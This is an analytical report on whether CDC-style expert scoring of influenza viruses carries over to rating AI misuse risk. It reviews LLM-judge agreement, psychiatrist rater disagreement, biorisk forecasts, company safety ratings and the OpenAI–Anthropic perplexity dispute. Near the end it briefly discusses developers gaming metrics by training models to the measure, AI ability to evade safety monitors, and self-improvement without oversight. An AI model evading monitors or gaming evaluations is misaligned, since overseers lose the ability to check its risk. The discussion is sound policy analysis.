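Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied software that writes a clinical note after a medical consultation. They needed to know how much each fact would matter if the note left it out. Two AI models that graded the facts without written criteria agreed with a kappa of only 0.18, while two models that used a written rubric reached 0.66.

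The models and the facts they graded changed along with the rubric. The models without a rubric were successive versions from the same family and graded 171 facts, while the models with a rubric came from different families and graded 683. Related models should, if anything, agree more than unrelated ones, so the change of models probably does not explain the improvement in agreement. The different set of facts might explain some of it.

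The rubric also made the models grade more severely. When Fox and colleagues compared one model family's grades with and without the rubric, kappa was 0.39, so the rubric had noticeably changed the standard. The models' agreement when using the rubric does not show that the new standard was right.

As a partial check, two clinicians graded 32 findings under the same rubric. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 cases and differed by one grade in the other seven. But the rubric has only three grades (critical, supporting and peripheral), so a larger difference was possible only if one grade was critical and the other peripheral. The clinicians also graded different findings, so this check cannot measure how closely they would agree with each other.

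### Stable rankings and unstable labels

AI judges can disagree about individual answers and still rank models in nearly the same order. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) put 47 questions about women's health to 22 AI models, three times each. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored about 3,100 answers on 23 criteria. A formula converted those scores into a percentage and labelled each answer correct (80 percent or more), partially correct (45 to 79 percent) or incorrect (below 45 percent).

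The two judges gave the same label to 51.6 percent of the answers, with a kappa of 0.24. But the model rankings based on each judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92.

Rankings are more stable partly because each model's average covers about 141 answers, and partly because the models' average scores varied widely, from 35 to 72 percent.

A high correlation between judges across all 22 models is only weak evidence that they agree on the order of the best ones. Four of the best scored between 63.6 and 67.1 percent, so two judges could easily rank them differently without much effect on the correlation.

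Agreement again varied with the type of criterion. Kappa was 0.64 for whether an answer followed instructions, 0.50 for completeness, 0.19 for handling uncertainty and 0.15 for equity (such as attention to a patient's income and access to care). The judges agreed on 91.7 percent of the equity ratings, but the low kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 90 percent agreement.

### Mistakes that AI judges share

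Three AI judges may be less independent than three human experts, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public text and use similar designs and methods. Even models from different companies can therefore have the same weaknesses. Caban warns that systems from the same provider may share biases that inflate estimates of an evaluation's validity.

Fox and colleagues' main experiment shows how such a weakness can affect a whole group of judges. They made flawed copies of accurate clinical notes, either by removing a fact or by adding or changing one, and tested eight ways of setting up an AI judge. The judges scored the flawed note below the accurate one 79 to 94 percent of the time when it contained something false, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

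Fox and colleagues cite earlier research that traces this weakness to the models' design. The models process the words they are given and have nothing to attend to where a fact is missing. They also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. A panel of AI judges could therefore unanimously approve a note that a doctor would reject.

Rewording the instructions and letting the judges vote did not solve the problem. Results improved when a model first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 37 percent of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of accurate ones. This weakness could also matter in assessments of misuse risk, where an assessor has to notice which tests a developer did not run.

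Adding more AI judges does not always improve agreement. Caban describes a study by Gurram in which two people labelled the same material and agreed with a kappa of 0.84. A single AI judge reached 0.57, but a panel of three AI models reached only 0.43.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Human experts can also disagree widely, even after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric together, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. They then independently scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight items.

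| Item | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

All the reliability figures for a single rater are below 0.40, which Cicchetti classifies as poor. If other psychiatrists were similar to these, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that it would take 14 of them to give the severity item a reliability of 0.75.

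The most striking disagreement was about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to nearly all the replies that the second gave a 4.

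The interviews also showed broader differences. One psychiatrist first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not seek help again. The third said that the same reply could suit one cultural community and be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying coherent but incompatible principles, and that an average of their scores may not represent any psychiatrist's view.

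That explanation fits the boundaries item well, because each psychiatrist applied their own standard consistently. But a rubric could settle that question by stating whether a reply must include an explicit reminder. Raters would then probably agree more, even if some thought the rule was wrong. It would be harder to write a rule about how much risk is acceptable in a reply that keeps a suicidal person talking.

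Some of the low figures may also have a statistical cause. One psychiatrist's averages for severity and likelihood of harm were both above 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room for scores to differ between replies. The meaning of those scores is also unclear, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every item but later say that higher harm scores indicate more harm.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, which are among the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points on those replies, modestly more than the 0.46 points on replies about attention-deficit disorder.

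Scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the psychiatrists hardly separated the two.

### Estimates of AI-enabled biological risk

The closest evidence on catastrophic misuse itself comes from studies that asked experts for probabilities. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The survey asked how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how particular AI abilities would change that probability.

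In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in its study put the annual risk at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems.

The medians do not show how far apart the experts were. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later survey in which the institute asked a similar question. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the participants answered 0.005 percent or less and another quarter answered 1 percent or more. Those two figures correspond to one such disaster in 20,000 years and one in 100 years, a 200-fold difference.

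Participants' estimates differ by much more than the fivefold increase that the median expert in the earlier study attributed to AI. Experts might still agree about that increase, since someone who starts at 0.01 percent and someone who starts at 1 percent could both believe that a new ability would multiply the risk by five. Whether they agree matters for any assessment of uplift, but the published medians do not show it.

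Participants in the later survey had also predicted the results of a trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Those who predicted more accurately gave much the same estimates of epidemic risk as those who did worse, so their accuracy on the trial offers little help in choosing between high and low estimates.

Most participants in the original study were wrong in the same direction on one question that could be checked. They expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That performance met the condition for the 1.5 percent estimate.

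The experts also thought safeguards would make a large difference. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even then, it fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Two assessors who agree about a model's abilities could therefore reach different estimates if they assume different safeguards.

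### Reviewing one model of the risk

Righetti took a more detailed approach in the GovAI report on bioterrorism, which estimates the risk that one person or a very small group will deliberately cause an epidemic. The model multiplies estimates for separate factors, including how many people have the necessary skills, how many of them would try and how often an attack would spread. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own numbers. The table shows the estimated annual chance of such an epidemic, with ranges meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

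| | Baseline | With AI that helps in the laboratory and with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Median of reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The medians were close, but individual reviewers often disagreed. For some steps, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's, so each had nearly ruled out values the other considered likely.

The typical reviewer was also very uncertain, and more so as the questions moved from technical ability towards real harm. The upper end of the reviewer's range was about 10 times the lower end for the number of people with the necessary skills, 100 times for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 times for the expected number of deaths.

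The similar medians are weak evidence that independent experts would reach the same answer. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, which may have drawn their answers towards his. They later saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own. Righetti also co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's study, and the institute recommended the five forecasters because of their answers to it. The two projects therefore share people and ideas, even though they cover somewhat different events.

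### Ratings of AI companies

Several groups use rubrics to rate AI companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

SaferAI's procedure does not allow anyone to calculate how well its raters agreed, because only one person initially scored each criterion. One researcher scored three of the four parts, and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The study reports no agreement coefficient, but it publishes the quotations and reasons behind all 780 scores, so another team could score the same documents and compare.

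The criteria leave room for disagreement. A company gets 25 percent for addressing a criterion "partially" and 50 percent for addressing it "moderately", and SaferAI acknowledges that the boundary is not always clear. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one across that boundary would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would be enough to put Google DeepMind, which scored 20 percent, ahead of Meta, which scored 21 percent.

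Two other ratings put those companies in the opposite order. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also rated Google DeepMind higher. Both ratings are based on the companies' frameworks and on other evidence, such as their safety research and the documents they publish about individual models.

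SaferAI attributes the different order to this difference in scope. Its rating counts only the commitments in a company's framework, and Meta's contains more explicit commitments on some points. As with the CDC's and WHO's scores for the swine influenza virus, readers cannot tell from the published totals how much of the difference comes from disagreement and how much from the groups setting out to measure different things.

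## Whether the influenza tool's design carries over to AI models

Someone who wants to score AI models the way the CDC scores viruses has to accept six premises:

1. Raters can say exactly what they are scoring.
2. They can divide the judgement into separate items and tie each one to evidence that people can observe.
3. All raters see the same evidence.
4. The two influenza questions, emergence and impact, have counterparts in misuse.
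5. A weighted sum suits the decision that officials or companies have to make.
6. The people whom a score affects cannot distort it.

The influenza tool meets several of these conditions only roughly, so an objection matters most where AI models clearly meet them less well than viruses do. Separate panels will disagree if raters score different things or see different evidence. If the questions or the formula are wrong for misuse, panels could agree perfectly on a score that is of little use.

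### A strain and a model

In 2024, CDC experts scored A/Texas/37/2024, a virus from one patient. Laboratories can grow it, read its genes and share it. A trained model is in one way even better defined, because it is a file of numbers, called weights, and every copy is identical.

But what a model can do for an attacker depends on the tools it can operate, the filters around it and any fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), as well as its weights. Amazon's model, for example, no longer exceeded the radiological thresholds after the company added safeguards. Gupta and colleagues stress that their findings guided decisions about release and do not describe the model that customers later used. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards. Two evaluators could therefore both score "the same model" correctly and still disagree,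 because one tested it before such a change and the other afterwards.

An evaluator can avoid this confusion by scoring a named configuration, meaning one version on one date with a stated set of tools and safeguards. Influenza experts have a milder form of the same problem. The CDC treated the Texas strain as a prototype for a branch of H5N1, and its evidence on drug resistance included a study of more than 1,000 related viruses. H5N1 kept changing in cattle and birds, and the CDC scored two more strains nine months later.

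Naming a configuration works well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but badly for one with public weights, because the assessor has to consider whatever a determined person could turn the model into. Two panels that imagined different alterations would in effect be scoring different models. Viruses change through mutation and natural selection, whereas people alter models on purpose and may choose exactly the change that makes misuse easier.

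### Separate items and lasting evidence

The influenza tool's elements overlap, but they can still vary separately. For example, a virus can spread easily between laboratory animals even when many people are immune to it. AI abilities may be harder to separate. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single capabilities index, which makes sense mainly because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch estimates that the leading models gain about as much each year as GPT-5 gained over GPT-4.5. If several rubric items each described an ability, a new model might gain a point on all of them for the same reason, and a weighted total would count that gain several times.

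Tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, appeared in 2020. The best model at the time, GPT-3, scored 43.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. By 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent. GPT-4o added 2.3 points the next year, and GPT-4.1 another 1.5 the year after. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93 percent, and AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

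A criterion that required 85 percent on MMLU would have separated GPT-4 from GPT-3, but not from any later model. Harder tests can also quickly stop distinguishing between models, as OpenAI's rapid gains on Irregular's Easy cybersecurity challenges suggest. Influenza criteria become outdated too, as the CDC's antiviral criteria did when a new class of drug appeared, but this takes years.

Neither problem rules out scoring items separately. Models' abilities may rise together, but their safeguards and availability need not rise with them. Marshall and colleagues found very large differences in how often models refuse dangerous biology prompts. The Global Risk Index already assesses a biology tool's availability separately from its capabilities.

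Criteria can also be based on what people achieve instead of a test score. Amazon's main criterion is whether a model improves a non-expert's plan beyond what public tools allow, which remains sensible after any particular exam has become too easy. But public tools also improve, and as capable free models spread, an evaluator who lets the comparison group use them will find less uplift than one who allows only a search engine.

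Gupta and colleagues observe that existing studies are hard to compare because they differ in who counts as a non-expert, which threats they cover, what the baseline is, how experts score the results and how the scores lead to a decision. A common rubric could settle all of these points, though someone would have to keep the baseline up to date.

### Who holds the evidence

Members of the WHO's influenza panel all start from the same profile of the virus, and the CDC publishes a summary of the evidence for each element after its experts have scored it. In its Texas report, for example, the CDC states that the virus spread through the air to four of six ferrets. A second panel would be working from the same result, even if it might interpret it differently.

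AI developers hold much of the comparable evidence on their own models and decide who sees it. A recent example concerns a different risk, the use of AI to speed up AI research. The evaluation group METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

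METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Readers therefore saw the conclusions but not the evidence experts were most likely to disagree about. If a second group reached a different conclusion, outsiders could not tell whether it had interpreted the evidence differently or had never seen it.

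Outsiders can be wrong even about basic facts. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its models released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), this was far less than outsiders had assumed.

Developers have another reason to be secretive about misuse, since a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker. They could still describe how they ran their tests, but their descriptions are often incomplete. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that applied STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, and found no model report that met it.

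Companies could solve much of this by giving evaluators private access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. The evaluators could then all see the same evidence, even if the public could not.

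Such an arrangement would also allow two organisations to score the same model from the same files without consulting each other. Neither influenza agency appears to have published a test of this kind. Anthropic does not mention one among the evaluators' tasks, which are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. Access to one company would also do little to help compare it with its competitors unless they offered similar access.

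### People who choose and adapt

The obvious counterparts to emergence and impact are how likely somebody is to misuse a model and how much harm would follow. A virus's chance of spreading between people depends on its biology, which the CDC does not change by publishing a score, and on how often people meet infected animals. The likelihood of misuse, however, depends on people who can read about a model's safeguards, switch to another model or wait for the next one.

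If two models offer an attacker equal help and one developer makes its safeguards much stricter, attackers may switch to the other model. That model would then be more likely to be misused, so its score would have to rise even though the model itself had not changed. Publishing the scores could shift the risk again, since attackers could use high scores to choose a model.

Experts also disagree widely about how likely such events are, as their answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about epidemics showed.

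A panel can avoid forecasting attackers' choices by asking how much a model would help a certain kind of person if that person wanted to cause harm. Amazon's study took this approach. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a set of motives, as well as a type of weapon and a target. The experts who graded the plans did not have to estimate how many such people exist. Righetti's model of bioterrorism similarly separates the number of people with the necessary skills from the number who would try.

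The IRAT's impact question is conditional, because it asks how much harm a virus would do if it began to spread. That form of question carries over to AI fairly well. But a panel that answers only conditional questions measures uplift, which is only part of the risk. It could correctly give a model a high score even if nobody able to exploit the model wanted to. Someone would still have to judge how many people are likely to try, and specialists in biology or software may be poorly qualified to do that.

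### A ranking or a line

The CDC created the IRAT "to prioritize and maximize pandemic preparedness investments". An official with a limited budget can rank the viruses and fund preparations in that order, so their order matters more than their exact scores. AI developers use their frameworks to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A score used for that purpose has to mean the same thing every time, even when a panel sees only one model.

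The rules that define these lines are not weighted sums. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two descriptions. Amazon counts a model as providing uplift in a domain only if it meets every criterion for that domain. In the invented example below, three models receive scores on three equally weighted items, and three different rules determine whether each model crosses the line.

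| | Item scores | Average of at least 6 | Every item at least 5 | Any item at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9, 9, 2 | Yes (6.7) | No | Yes |
| Model B | 6, 6, 6 | Yes (6.0) | Yes | No |
| Model C | 8, 3, 3 | No (4.7) | No | Yes |

Raters could agree on all nine scores and still disagree about which models need stronger safeguards if they combine the scores differently. The best rule for combining them depends on how the harm would come about. If an attacker needs the model's help with every step, one low score should be enough to keep the model below the threshold for stronger safeguards. One high score should be enough to put it above the threshold if each item describes a separate way to cause a catastrophe. Averaging suits neither case, because high and low scores offset each other.

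Many decisions about AI are nevertheless about how to allocate scarce resources. A government institute cannot test every model in depth, and the Global Risk Index had to shortlist biology tools before assessing any. Gupta and colleagues recommend distinguishing carefully between preliminary screening signals and confirmed findings of risk. A weighted sum might be good enough for screening, even if no company should base a release decision on it. US officials used the IRAT in roughly this way when they chose an H5N1 vaccine in 2014.

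Screening models by a sum can also miss a dangerous one. If evaluators examined only models with an average score of at least 6, they would skip Model C, which is dangerous in one way and harmless in the others.

### Scores that companies want to influence

The experts who scored the Texas virus came from six parts of the federal government. They had some stake in the result, since the CDC later cited it to support the government's own response. But none of these agencies could change the virus to improve its score or had a product launch that depended on the result.

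An AI developer can influence its model's score by paying the evaluator, choosing which evidence to share, or training the model to do well on whatever the evaluator measures. Sometimes the developer does the evaluation itself. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, tested Amazon's model, although they limited their own discretion by setting the criteria in advance.

One possible answer is to replace the raters with a measure that a computer can calculate. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about one such measure, perplexity.

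### The dispute over perplexity

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token, or small piece of text, in a huge collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. To see how well it worked, they run the model on text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

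L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first correct token, and so on. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power L. If a model assigns every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

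On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI also published its own figures for the first time, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). These must be loss values, since perplexity cannot be less than 1. Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until people could better understand and monitor AI models.

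OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

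Two people who measure perplexity using the same model, text and software should get the same number, so the problem of rater agreement disappears. Perplexity doesn't solve the other two problems, which are comparing companies and knowing what the number measures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

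Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table shows figures from Kaplan's reply, as reported by Faisal. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
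| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they are almost three years apart.

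Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and so avoid a limit while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text.

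Auditors would probably notice that trick, but a company could try a subtler one, such as making the model assign one token in every hundred a probability 22,000 times too low. That would raise the model's loss by 0.1, which is about half of OpenAI's total improvement since GPT-3.5 if OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms per token.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that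 a company with a stock of unused methods could catch up very quickly if the limit were relaxed or the company broke it.

Pachocki had already acknowledged several difficulties, including comparing companies. Companies test their models on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Faisal reports that the OpenAI and Anthropic curves can be compared in shape but not in height. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test data.

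A more basic weakness of perplexity as a measure of misuse risk is that it describes the model before reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers also teach it to be harmless. Two models from the same pretraining run could have the same perplexity even if one refuses every dangerous request and the other refuses none. The dispute was also mainly about a different danger, since Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan's alternative measures are overall capability after training, the ability to evade safety monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research.

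The perplexity proposal also still needs some of the human judgement that a calculated measure was supposed to remove. Larsen and colleagues want competent auditors to read a company's training methods and data, and perhaps to train its models further to reveal hidden abilities. Even then, people might disagree about what counts as cheating, because a company could have good reasons to change its training objective or how it divides text. They still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party rules on these disputes, and consider it harder to game than a company's promise to write a convincing safety case.

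Developers might find an expert panel harder to game than a formula, because they cannot calculate the panel's score in advance and train a model to achieve it. Experts can also notice suspicious results. But a company can pressure experts, especially if it chooses and pays them, as the six companies in the White House accord will do with their auditors. A panel's independence would be more credible if someone other than the developer appointed its members and controlled the tests.

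### The parts that transfer most easily

Some parts of the CDC's procedure, such as written criteria, do not depend on the weights, the sum or the split between emergence and impact. Clearer wording probably helped the experts who rated jobs for infection risk, and it might have resolved the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries. Gupta and colleagues recommend setting criteria and baselines before a study begins, which would also stop a company from choosing them after seeing the results.

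Separate scores with written reasons would help evaluators find the source of a disagreement. Readers can trace much of the gap between the two swine influenza assessments to population immunity only because both agencies published their scores for each element. Evaluators can do something similar when evidence is confidential. METR's report on Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

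Evaluators could also state their confidence, as influenza experts do. For AI models, confidence should depend partly on how much access the evaluator had. Someone who spent two weeks testing a model from outside the company and someone who read the company's internal test logs might both give it a 6, but the first evaluator would have much less evidence for that score.

AI evaluators could also easily copy the CDC's practice of rescoring. The CDC tells readers that its results reflect what experts knew at the time and that later findings may change them. AI evaluators would probably have to rescore more often than the CDC, which assessed H7N9 yearly, because a developer can change a model's safeguards without renaming the model, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Pro.
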